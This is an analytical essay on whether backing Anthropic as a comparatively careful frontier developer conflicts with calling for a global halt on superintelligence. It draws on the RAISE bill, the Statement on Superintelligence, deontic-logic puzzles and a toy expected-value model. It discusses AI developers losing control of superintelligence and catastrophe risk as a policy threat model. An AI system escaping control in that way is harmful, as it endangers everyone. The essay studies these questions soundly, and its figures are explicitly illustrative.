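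Her argument about lobbying is stronger, though she overstates it too. In 2025, both chambers of New York's legislature passed the RAISE bill, which set safety rules for frontier developers. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and speaks for it on policy, complained that the bill's definitions were unclear and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents too short. He also warned that it could bring multi-million-dollar fines for minor technical violations, and that this was a real risk to smaller companies. Alex Bores, the bill's author, called this misleading. The bill applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on computing power for final training runs, and courts normally reserve maximum fines for severe violations. Bores had the stronger argument, at least about smaller companies.

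Elmore writes that most of Anthropic's private lobbying is the same as other AI companies', but election spending does not fit that claim well. According to figures in the thread started by Samin, a political fund linked to OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz spent $2 million opposing Bores, who wrote an AI safety bill, while one linked to Anthropic spent $0.5 million supporting him.

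Her main claim, however, is about reputation, and it could be true even if Anthropic lobbied well. It is an empirical claim with little direct evidence behind it. Elmore cites no survey or experiment showing that people who hear about a careful developer become less willing to support a halt. The indirect evidence is mixed:

- Samin says that dozens of people do capabilities work at Anthropic who would refuse to do it at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. If he is right, the company's reputation has directly added to the number of people advancing the technology. (He has no strong objection to alignment work there.)
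- A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of Anthropic's sympathisers write, polled its readers about AI. Of 39 votes, 13% were for never building AI with general human-level abilities, 26% for pausing now and 21% for pausing after some particular event or threshold. That is 60% for some kind of halt, which does not suggest that Anthropic has talked the community out of one. But 39 volunteers are a tiny sample, and another user replied, under a copy of Max Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, that the community's money and influence were on the other side.
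- Warnings from inside a company known for caution may carry more weight than warnings from outside. Coxon's resignation attracted attention partly because of where he worked.

Pace thinks Anthropic could do far more to bring about a halt in AI development by shutting down. He asked when anyone had last closed a multi-billion-dollar business on ethical grounds, let alone because it might cause extinction. He expected the closure to frighten the public and the staff of other companies into taking the danger seriously. Nanda doubted it would affect other developers much. Neither could point to a precedent, and Anthropic could try this only once.

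The effect on recruitment is probably real, since some people say they would work on frontier AI only at Anthropic. The effect on legislation is much more doubtful, because a company can make voters comfortable with an industry while giving legislators frightening evidence about it, and nobody has measured which matters more.

### An excuse open to every developer

Elmore accuses Anthropic's leaders of using "selective counterfactuals". She says they compare a world in which they build superintelligence with one in which worse people build it, but leave out the world in which they help stop anyone from building it. She thinks the whole field has adopted this reasoning to excuse its work.

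The history of the industry gives her some support. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders then left OpenAI promising to take more care. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, satirizes this pattern. It calls on worried staff to leave and found a safer frontier company, overseen by a non-profit board that can fire the chief executive, and claims that nobody has ever thought of this before. OpenAI had such a board, which fired Altman in 2023, but he returned within days. The repeated pattern does not prove, however, that each new company made things worse.

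A calculation from the LessWrong thread illustrates the excuse. Suppose someone at Anthropic puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% if Anthropic builds AI with general human-level abilities, and at 30% if another company does. One participant objected that Anthropic would achieve this 15-point reduction only if it got there first and the others then refrained from building their own. If the chance of both is one in three, the overall risk is 25% (a third of 15% plus two thirds of 30%), a reduction of only five points, which the extra hurry of a race could wipe out.

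Suppose that the staff of two rival companies believe the same about their own employers. At most one of the three groups can be right, because three companies cannot each be half as dangerous as the other two. Yet all three think they have a good reason to race. As in Carlsmith's stag hunt, each company, by hurrying, helps create the danger it cites as its reason for taking part. This can happen even if no one is lying or unusually reckless.

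David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers are partly driven by the thought that "If we don't do it, somebody else will", and that they are wrong to think stopping is impossible, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The AI race depends on enormous numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them. He argued that it could not continue at anything like its present pace if no company anywhere could get these.

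Krueger also mentioned other motives, saying that some developers want to make a great deal of money and some would welcome AI replacing humanity as the next step in evolution. A developer with those motives would carry on whatever its rivals did, so the rivals who fear it did not create the danger, and one company's exit may not stop it. A developer's claim to be more cautious than its rivals can also be true even though every developer can make it. Most drivers think they are better than average, and roughly half of them are right. But since the worst developer could make the same claim as the best, outsiders should give it almost no weight and look for other evidence.

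Participants in the thread discussed how much one developer's exit would slow the others. One, a machine-learning expert who had given up capabilities work about ten years earlier, did not know whether that decision had made any difference. Another guessed that AI would arrive five to ten years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. This participant cited o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024 that was trained to reason at length before answering, and said that many researchers had been experimenting with the idea but invested heavily in it only after OpenAI showed that it worked. A third thought that breakthroughs often depend on a few people with an unpopular idea, and doubted that someone else would have produced OpenAI's first GPT model a month later if Alec Radford had not pursued it.

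These examples are fair evidence that leaders matter, but they are better evidence for several leaders stopping together than for one stopping alone. The participant who gave the five-to-ten-year estimate valued a single exit mainly as a step towards the other two. The examples also concern ideas that nobody had yet shown to work, whereas others can keep using a public method after its inventor leaves.

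Much therefore depends on whether people treat the race as inevitable. Pace compared those who do to a general who says that war is bound to come and the only question is how quickly it will end. Such a general would never accept responsibility for starting a war. *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)* makes a related complaint about Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis. All three have said they would like to slow down or have more time, but they seldom talk about it, and when they do, they insist that coordination could never happen, a convenient belief for the head of an AI company.

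Saunders suggests a way to test a developer's excuse that it races only because of a worse rival. If he had joined the Manhattan Project to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, he would have wanted to leave as soon as Hitler was no longer likely to build one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left for that reason in 1944, while nearly all his colleagues stayed. By the same test, a developer that gives this excuse ought to say which rival it means and what would show that the threat had passed.

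### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known attempt to state an absolute standard came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), it released the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in".

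Neither condition depends on how a developer compares with its rivals, so the prohibition would apply to the most careful company as much as to the least careful. The demand for scientific consensus concerns the size of the risk, while the demand for public buy-in resembles Pace's point about consent. One signatory combined the two in *The perpetual technological cage*, arguing that without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits.

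The statement gives no number for an acceptable risk. Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, read it as requiring a very low risk but not zero, since he does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. It is also narrower than many of its critics supposed. A company that sold tools for medicine or programming and never attempted superintelligence would comply, but it would not satisfy someone who wants all frontier development to stop now.

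The Statement on Superintelligence won over some people who had not backed earlier calls for a pause. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which also organized the statement, had called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Mowshowitz declined to sign that letter but signed the new statement. The investor Albert Wenger had also held back from earlier appeals for a pause, and he explained in *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence* why he was signing the statement.

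Hardin (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, lists an unusual mix of signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, an AI adviser to the Pope and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The institute reported more than 15,000 signatures on the day of the launch, and the Center for AI Safety later put the total at over 50,000. The list is good evidence that worry about superintelligence crosses party lines, but much weaker evidence of scientific consensus, because most of the famous names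 are not scientists.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but that does not follow, because a person can want some regulation and still want the country to develop it first. The 64% is the more useful figure, though it comes from an organisation that was campaigning for that answer.

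Tegmark reported in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he had personally invited the heads of all the US frontier companies to sign and that none did. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it did not ask them to refrain from anything. Tegmark concluded that people worried about AI safety were splitting into those who want to race to superintelligence safely and those who do not want to race. He added that company funding does not fully predict which side people take. Someone at a leading company had told him that they would have signed if they had not feared the professional consequences.

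Others who shared some of his worries had different reasons. An OpenAI employee replied that the statement was too vague to turn into good law, since nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how work on it differs from other AI research. The employee also expected a prohibition to drive development into secrecy, which they thought would be terrible for safety. Another reader would happily have signed the condition about scientific consensus but objected to the one about public buy-in, arguing that elites helped defend free speech, immigration and free markets against popular opinion. This objection directly challenges the argument from consent, but it is less persuasive when everyone could die, because an unpopular trade policy, unlike extinction, can be reversed.

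According to Mowshowitz, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought that enforcing the prohibition would require a global body with dangerous amounts of power. Ball also could not see how safety research would proceed if development were forbidden until someone had shown it to be safe. Tegmark answered that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied, correctly, that child labour laws are far easier to enforce. The signatories have not shown that their prohibition is workable, but a person can reasonably call a risk unacceptable before knowing how to prevent it.

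In *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence*, the LessWrong user Ishual and others say they privately circulated a similar statement among alignment researchers, and that some who agreed with it declined to sign. These researchers disliked an ambiguous term, saw no mechanism for lifting the ban, did not want the exposure, or preferred to save the safety community's limited political capital for the aftermath of a catastrophe. The organisers replied that governments can lift any ban, and that people who want to use a crisis well have to prepare opinion beforehand. They suggested that nervous researchers promise to sign once enough colleagues had done so.

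One reader of Tegmark's post was annoyed that it left no room for a third position, which is to try for global coordination, invest in safety in case that fails, and accept that a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* likewise calls the division into two camps counterproductive. The complaint is a fair criticism of Tegmark's post, but it is not a reason to refuse to sign the Statement. The Statement asks for a prohibition on everyone and does not mention stopping alone, so someone could sign it and still work at Anthropic.

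## Whether both judgments can be right at once

Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which would prohibit what their employers are trying to build. They may be inconsistent, or they may think that no company should be doing this work but that, since some are doing it anyway, one of them may still deserve help. That view comes naturally to many people who worry about AI. Carlsmith held both judgments when he joined Anthropic.

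It sounds odd to help someone do what nobody should do. Philosophers have studied two simpler puzzles of this kind, one about a murderer and one about a professor who procrastinates. Neither puzzle was about AI companies, so the comparisons with developers below are new, and a reader can reject them while accepting the philosophy.

### Murdering gently

Some duties, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, apply only after a person has broken another duty. For example, you should not hurt your friend, but if you have, you should apologise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that these obligations matter because most people neglect their duties from time to time and should then make the best of a bad situation.

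In 1984 the philosopher James Forrester published an awkward example. Smith must not murder Jones. But a violent murder is worse than a gentle one, so if Smith does murder Jones, he must do it gently. Both statements seem right, yet the standard rules of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, turn them into a contradiction. Joaquin (2023), in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*, reconstructs the argument, which in a slightly shorter form goes like this:

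1. Smith ought not to murder Jones.
2. If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently.
3. Smith does murder Jones.
4. So Smith ought to murder Jones gently.
5. Anyone who murders gently murders.
6. So Smith ought to murder Jones.

Line 6 contradicts line 1 and is absurd in itself. It relies on the rule that if doing one thing logically involves doing another, a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. Forrester suspected that this rule was the "rotten apple". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* describes an older example in which the rule also fails. Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. Nobody can help a robbed man unless someone has robbed him, but it does not follow that someone ought to have robbed him.

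One can also stop the argument at line 4 by denying that the conditional duty ever becomes an unconditional duty to murder gently. Joaquin prefers to say that duties attach to commands and not to facts, which makes the argument ill-formed. He reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution, but none of them thinks that Smith should kill Jones.

The duty to murder gently comes from comparing only ways of murdering, so meeting it doesn't give Smith permission to kill. If he murders gently, he keeps that duty but breaks the much more important duty not to murder.

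In the case of AI, the important duty would be not to build superintelligence with today's understanding of how to control it. The conditional duty would be that anyone who builds it anyway should test their models, protect them from theft and tell the public about the dangers. A developer that does these things better than its rivals deserves credit but has still broken the important duty. Inferring "Anthropic ought to build this" from "Anthropic ought to build this more carefully than it does" would repeat the mistake in line 6.

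The comparison has limits. Jones lives if Smith stays at home, whereas another company may build superintelligence if Anthropic stops, which was Nanda's objection to Pace's talk of murder. Smith's duty to be gentle also doesn't settle whether anyone else may help him. Suppose a bystander gives Smith a painless poison to replace his knife. This spares Jones some pain if Smith was certain to kill him anyway, but it helps to kill Jones if Smith would have lost his nerve with the knife. Safety research at a frontier developer can go wrong in the same way if it makes a system just safe enough for the company to go ahead.

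So it matters whether the wrong is going to happen regardless. The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones built this into their solution to such puzzles, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests on a promise. You promise on Monday to help a friend on Friday, and you always see her on Saturday. Ideally, you keep the promise and have nothing to apologise for, but once it is settled that you will not keep it, you ought to apologise. Carmo and Jones treat these as two kinds of duty, ideal and actual. The encyclopedia reasonably objects that they look like ordinary duties in force at different times, and that the duty to help lasts as long as you can still help, so writing an apology on Thursday does not release you from it.

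### Professor Procrastinate

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 paper "Oughts, Options, and Actualism" describes Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. If he declines, someone else will write an adequate one. He is able to write the review himself, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and it will never be written, which is the worst outcome.

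Possibilists think he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. Actualists think he ought to decline, because of what he would actually do after accepting. Each view has an unattractive consequence. Possibilism implies that he ought to accept even though accepting will lead to the worst result. Timmerman and Cohen object that actualism lets people avoid moral obligations, since the professor's laziness gets him out of the work. In their later handbook chapter, *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, they argue for a third view, hybridism, which comes in several versions, so the dispute is not over.

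The rule behind line 6 of the murder argument gives possibilists some support. As Cohen and Timmerman explain, it implies that anyone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. So if the professor ought to accept and write, he ought to accept. Anyone who blames that rule for the gentle murder problem should be suspicious of it here too.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, thought that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and then write, though he cannot do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their reply that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, so he would no longer have a duty to decline.

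*Chancy Decisions* points out that this works only if there is a definite fact about what he would do. Suppose all anyone knows is that, if he accepts, he is 95% likely not to write the review. Even if he accepts and does write it, the odds were terrible when he accepted. Today he can decide only whether to accept, not whether he will later write the review. The post concludes that he ought to decline, and that accepting and writing would merely be a welcome surprise.

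A company that joins the race intending to leave before it becomes too dangerous resembles the professor. The best outcome might be that it joins, improves the industry's habits and stops in time. Staying out would be second best, and joining without stopping would be worst. A possibilist could approve of joining because the company is able to stop. An actualist would ask how likely it is to stop, and would count its good intentions only as evidence of that. Actualism seems the better guide here, because a company that fails to stop could kill people who never had a say, whereas the professor's failure only leaves an author without a review.

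The two views disagree only about how an agent should treat its own future choices. Both allow it to take other people's behaviour as given. So Anthropic's defenders are not doing what the professor does when they say that OpenAI or a Chinese company will carry on regardless. They may be wrong about Anthropic's rivals, but that would be an ordinary factual mistake. Anthropic's leaders would be doing what the professor does if they treated Anthropic's own participation as a fact about the world, for instance by saying that the race is happening anyway when they are among the people running it. If developers could escape a duty to stop by being determined to continue, the most stubborn developers would have the fewest duties. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) describes cases like the professor's as ones of apparent irrationality, irresponsibility or bad faith.

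An outsider is in a different position. The philosopher Douglas Portmore has argued that even if the professor's friends ought to advise him to decline the review, it doesn't follow that he ought to decline. His friends have to base their advice on what they expect him to do, but he could just write the review. In the same way, an outsider might reasonably advise a company that is certain to keep building to spend more on safety, and still think it ought to stop.

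### Which standard fits which decision

Jackson and Pargetter also considered which options to compare when deciding what someone ought to do. In a passage quoted in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they write that this "depends on exactly which question you want the answer to." To find out whether someone ought to do a particular thing, they compare it with what the person would do instead. To find out what the person ought to do at a given time, they compare everything the person could do. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood disagrees about the first question. He thinks a person ought not to do something awful when a better option is available, even if they would otherwise do something worse.

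*The Stakes* regards this as mostly a quarrel about words, because everyone agrees that the awful action is better than the worse one and that the person should do the good one. This fairly describes much of the argument about Anthropic. One person may compare Anthropic only with a more reckless developer, while another also considers a halt. They can accept all of each other's judgments and still give opposite answers when asked whether Anthropic should be building superintelligence.

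But people have to act on one answer or the other, so their actual options matter. A workable rule is to hold people responsible for what they can change and let them take the rest as given. Under this rule, a relative standard suits some decisions and an absolute standard suits others.

A government deciding whether to license or ban a technology should use an absolute standard. It can stop every developer in its territory, so it cannot excuse one on the ground that the others would carry on. But it cannot simply order developers abroad to stop, so it may have to compare the risk of being overtaken with the risk of continuing, as in Carlsmith's example of two countries. Even then, it can try to negotiate, which a company's employee or customer cannot do, and it should not treat the foreign race as inevitable until it has tried.

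An individual legislator usually has to choose between a particular bill and no bill. If the bill would reduce the danger and nothing stronger can pass, a legislator who thinks it far too weak should probably still vote for it. The comparison changes if passing the weak bill would end the demand for a stronger one.

A relative standard is mostly enough for a person choosing a chatbot, because one subscription has no noticeable effect on the race between developers. Buying nothing is also an option, and it deserves more serious consideration the more a buyer would spend. A corporation that spends hundreds of millions of dollars with a developer helps finance that developer's next model. A government department that buys from the least bad supplier is part of a state that could have set a minimum standard for all suppliers.

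Someone deciding whether to take a job needs both standards. An applicant cannot stop the race, so they may compare employers. But they control what they build, and if they think nobody should be making these systems more capable, their employer's good ranking doesn't justify doing so. Safety work is easier to justify, provided it doesn't mainly serve to get a dangerous system released. Many applicants also promise themselves that they will leave if things go wrong, which puts them in the professor's position. Coxon did leave, so it is possible, but someone who has never given up a good salary and a group of friends over a principle should perhaps assume they are less likely to do so than they feel when they accept the offer.

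Public praise is the hardest of these to get right because its effect depends mostly on how people interpret it. The statement "Anthropic is the most careful developer" can be true and still leave listeners believing that Anthropic is careful enough.

### Saying both in public

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early example of making both judgments. Before its AI safety summit in the autumn of 2023, the British government asked seven companies to describe their safety policies. In October Soares published his opinion of six of these policies. He thought none of them was close to adequate, and he wrote that they all implied "imposing huge and unnecessary risks on civilization". But he also thought some were importantly better than others.

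Soares then ranked the companies' policies, putting Anthropic first and OpenAI a little behind. Google DeepMind and Microsoft followed after a large gap, then Amazon after another, with Meta far behind in last place. Matthew Gray, who had read the policies more closely, put OpenAI about level with Anthropic. Soares was ranking documents, and he wrote that what matters is how companies behave. He added that Anthropic and OpenAI passed only a much lower bar, paying lip service to many of the right priorities.

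His recommendations to governments did not depend on the ranking. He wanted limits on computing power and an indefinite halt to progress towards AI smarter than people. He also suggested that panels of independent actuaries estimate the risk from each major developer, to help decide whether any of them should continue. The ranking had the smaller use of showing which policies were worth copying. For example, he approved of companies starting to name conditions under which they would pause, though he found those conditions vague.

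The main objection to speaking like this is that the public will hear "unacceptable but preferable" as approval. The Effective Altruism Forum's automatic summary of Soares's article softened its criticism slightly in this way. It kept both judgments, calling the policies inadequate and some of the companies relatively better, but it credited Anthropic and OpenAI with taking the risks more seriously and dropped the remark about lip service. If a summary written for a specialist audience softens the criticism, a headline or a company's sales team could easily leave it out.

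Carlsmith's announcement had a similar problem, despite its length and care. A reader who admired his writing told him the parts in bold gave a very different picture from the rest. Another reader thought many Anthropic employees shared Carlsmith's alarm, but this reader could not see it guiding the company's lobbying. If that is right, the company benefits from its employees' good reputation while their reservations appear only on internet forums.

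Hubinger's reply to Coxon is evidence on the other side. He stayed at Anthropic, but the press repeated his estimate of the risk and his admission that the company had no plan. Few readers can have thought he was promoting the company. He was writing during a scandal, which helped, but he also gave a number and a plain admission, which are harder to soften than a careful paragraph about being net positive in expectation. Nobody seems to have tested the objection properly, for instance by showing people different versions of such a statement and asking what they thought the speaker wanted governments to do.

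Even if the objection is right about audiences, it does not make either judgment false. It is a reason to be careful with praise, but a much weaker reason to avoid a product or a safety job, since hardly anyone notices what most customers and employees do. Someone can praise a developer for a particular decision, such as holding back a dangerous model, while also saying that no company should be building superintelligence. They can also do something difficult to mistake for approval, such as signing a call for a prohibition.

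This is harder than it sounds for people who are careful about wording. When a reader asked Carlsmith why he hadn't signed the Statement on Superintelligence, he replied that he supported the right kind of global prohibition and might still sign. He had hesitated over the demand for strong public buy-in because he wanted to work out what kind of public support otherwise safe technology should require. That was a respectable reason, but anyone who knew only his actions and not his writing would have seen him join Anthropic and not sign the call for a ban.

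## How the odds of solving alignment change the value of a safer developer

If working at Anthropic makes a global prohibition less likely, an employee who wants one has to weigh that harm against the benefit of having a more careful company in the lead. Which is greater depends on how hard alignment turns out to be.

### A small model

Suppose that two developers are competing to build superintelligence and that one is safer than the other. Governments might stop both with a coordinated halt, an enforced agreement under which nobody develops more capable AI until stated conditions are met. Supporting the safer developer makes it more likely to lead, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. It may also make a halt less likely, as Elmore claims, which raises the risk. The net value of support is then:

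(rise in the chance that the safer developer leads) × (risk if the other leads − risk if the safer one leads) − (fall in the chance of a halt) × (risk without a halt − risk with one)

The numbers in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Support raises the safer developer's chance of leading from 45% to 55% and lowers the chance of a halt by 1 percentage point. Since the two developers are about equally likely to lead, the risk without a halt is the average of their risks. Some risk remains even with a halt, because somebody may cheat or governments may lift it too early. This remaining risk is higher if alignment is harder.

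| | Alignment is easy | Middling | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if the less safe developer leads | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Risk if the safer developer leads | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Risk without a halt | 1.5% | 40% | 97% |
| Risk with a halt | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Gain from safer leadership (points) | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Loss from a less likely halt (points) | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| Net value of support (points) | +0.1 | +1.7 | −0.5 |

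In the middling case, the developers' risks differ by 20 points, and a tenth of that is 2 points. A halt would cut the risk by 30 points, and a hundredth of that is 0.3 points. Support therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1.7 points overall.

No single person could shift the lead by 10 points, but most safety-minded researchers, customers and investors might together do so by choosing the same company. Whether support does good or harm, however, depends only on the ratio between its two effects. If an engineer's influence on both chances is a millionth as large, the net value of their support is also a millionth as large and has the same sign.

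### Where a safer leader matters most

A safer developer's care matters most if alignment is moderately hard. Even a careless developer will probably succeed if alignment is easy, and even a careful one will almost certainly fail if it is very hard.

The value of a halt, by contrast, keeps growing as alignment gets harder. In the middling case, raising the chance of a halt by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance that the safer developer leads by 1.5 points. In the very hard case, it is worth more than 33 points. This is why people who think alignment is very hard care so much about small effects on politics.

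Nobody knows which case is real, so a person has to give each one a probability. The table below shows these probabilities for an optimist, a pessimist and someone who is only mildly worried. The optimist is optimistic only by comparison, since their probabilities imply a 40% chance of catastrophe without a halt.

| | Mildly worried | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that alignment is easy, middling, very hard | 80%, 15%, 5% | 30%, 50%, 20% | 5%, 15%, 80% |
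| Risk without a halt | 12% | 40% | 84% |
| Net value if support makes a halt 1 point less likely | +0.3 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Net value if support does not affect a halt | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Net value if support makes a halt 1 point more likely | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.0 |

A pessimist about alignment should still want the safer developer to lead if supporting it has no effect on the chance of a halt. Nearly two thirds of the benefit comes from the middling case, which the pessimist thinks is only 15% likely. A pessimist who refuses to support Anthropic therefore needs a reason beyond pessimism, such as Elmore's claim that the company's good reputation protects the whole industry.

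Even a small drop in the chance of a halt could make support harmful. With these numbers, the threshold is about 0.8 percentage points for the pessimist and about 3.7 for the optimist. Nobody can measure political effects that finely, so the pessimist's −0.1 can't be distinguished from zero, and a pessimist who is certain that Anthropic does harm is overconfident.

One participant in a LessWrong discussion, who does think the effect is large, guessed that if an average frontier company does 100 units of harm per dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. They thought a superintelligence under Anthropic's control would be a bit less likely to kill everyone. But they also saw a significant chance, though below half, that Anthropic was the most harmful company, because its attention to safety might create a false sense of security and so prevent good regulation.

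A careful developer's warnings could instead make a halt more likely. The last term of the formula would then change sign, and support would be worthwhile even for someone certain that alignment is very hard. In that case, the net value would rise from −0.5 to +0.9 points because of the warnings, even though the developer would almost certainly fail to build a safe superintelligence.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that Coxon's warning became far more explosive when Hubinger backed it.

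*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter to the US government that Marks signed in July, is a more deliberate warning. It is good evidence that insiders can put a slowdown on the political agenda, but weaker evidence for supporting Anthropic in particular, because OpenAI's chief scientist also signed it. The signers also asked for the means to slow down, which is much less than asking for a halt.

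### What the arithmetic leaves out

Who leads matters only if there is no halt, but the formula omits the chance of a halt. If that chance is 20%, the gain from safer leadership shrinks by a fifth. The optimist's net value falls from +0.8 to +0.6, and the pessimist's from −0.1 to −0.2. The correction is small unless a halt is quite likely.

A more serious omission is the possibility that support speeds up the race and leads rivals to take less care. In the middle case, where the risk is already 40%, the whole net gain disappears if this effect adds only 1.7 percentage points to the risk, whoever leads.

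Readers argued about this on LessWrong in March 2023, after an Anthropic employee shared the company's account of its strategy there. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. One reader guessed, with about 30% confidence, that OpenAI had developed ChatGPT largely because someone had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. Another thought Anthropic deserved credit for passing up the investment and attention that an early release would have brought, and that OpenAI was responsible for releasing ChatGPT. They could both be right, because a company can hold back a model and still prompt its competitors to move faster.

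The value of a halt is also uncertain, but the numbers above are similar to those in two recent formal models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development goes at full speed. The chance falls to 40% if developers must first make a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. The model treats that requirement as a 12-month pause. The 35-point difference is close to the 30 points in the middling case.

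*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes a halt look much more valuable. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% if the developers race and 6.7% if all of them pause for 24 months. That difference of 73 percentage points is larger than even the difference in the very hard case above.

Both models rest on assumptions rather than measurements. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* takes its 75% and 40% from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fits the rest of the model to them. The results of *Agreements Have a Clock* depend heavily on how long the final surge in AI ability takes. If the surge takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the risk after the same 24-month pause is 26.1%, nearly four times as high.

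The timing of a halt also matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the danger rises so steeply that one month at the final rate would carry about a 70% chance of catastrophe. If that is realistic, a halt could come fairly late and still prevent most of the danger, but one a few months later could prevent almost none of it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* also considers a leader that pauses alone at the best moment and does safety research during the pause. The risk falls from 80% to 29%, so a leader willing to stop could be worth far more than the 20-point gap in the middling case. This is a reason to care who leads only if the leader would actually stop. The size of the gap between actual developers is still unknown.

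### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic made a similar argument without numbers well before its critics tried to quantify it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three scenarios, according to how hard it is to make advanced AI safe.

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. These include reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI. The main dangers are then misuse and social disruption.
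- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expected its safety research to have the most effect in the intermediate scenario, for much the same reason that the middling case has the largest net value in the model. The company wrote that if safety is easy, the stakes of anything it does are much lower.

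Anthropic said that in the pessimistic scenario, its role would be to collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could prevent the development of dangerous AI. It also described a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the right response might be to put everyone's efforts into safety research and halt AI progress in the meantime. In the model's terms, nearly all of the company's value in these scenarios would come from making a halt more likely, so by Anthropic's own account, a supporter who thinks alignment is very hard should judge the company mostly by whether it does that.

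It is hard to know which scenario is real. Anthropic warned that the most pessimistic ones might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, and that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It concluded that it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic or near-pessimistic scenario unless it had enough evidence that it was not.

The document gives no probabilities. In the LessWrong discussion, an employee of the company declined to offer an official estimate but thought that colleagues' views averaged out to roughly equal weights, with little evidence either way. Equal weights on the model's three cases imply a 46% chance of catastrophe without a halt, and a net value of +0.4 points for supporting the safer developer. The employee called a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario "absolutely terrifying" and applied a demanding absolute standard, writing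 that no potentially catastrophic system should be created without very compelling evidence against catastrophe.

The employee also explained why the company aimed much of its research at the easier scenarios. In those, it might be fairly simple to raise the chance of success from, say, 20% to 30%. Trying the obvious techniques first would also help researchers find out whether those techniques failed in subtle ways, which they would need to know to recognise a pessimistic scenario. This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it may not justify building more powerful models, because a model that nobody can control could do far more harm than a useless safety technique.

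Several readers objected along these lines. One wrote that even a one-in-three chance of a really pessimistic scenario was a lot to be accelerating towards. Another complained that equal weights let Anthropic defend building larger models against any argument. The company could answer warnings about the pessimistic scenario by appealing to the easier ones, and even in the pessimistic scenario it would keep building so that it could sound the alarm. This reader saw no explanation of how the alarm would work and no binding commitments, and would have preferred Anthropic to stop and work out how new abilities had emerged between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

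A further objection is that the people who start frontier developers may be too optimistic about alignment. If many careful people estimate how hard alignment is, each with some random error, those who overestimate the chance that a careful effort will succeed are the most likely to start a frontier developer, just as the winner of an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth. The founders' belief that their care will make the difference is therefore weaker evidence than if they had been picked at random. The argument applies to other developers too. It does not show that Anthropic's founders were wrong, but it is a good reason for them to trust their own estimates a little less.

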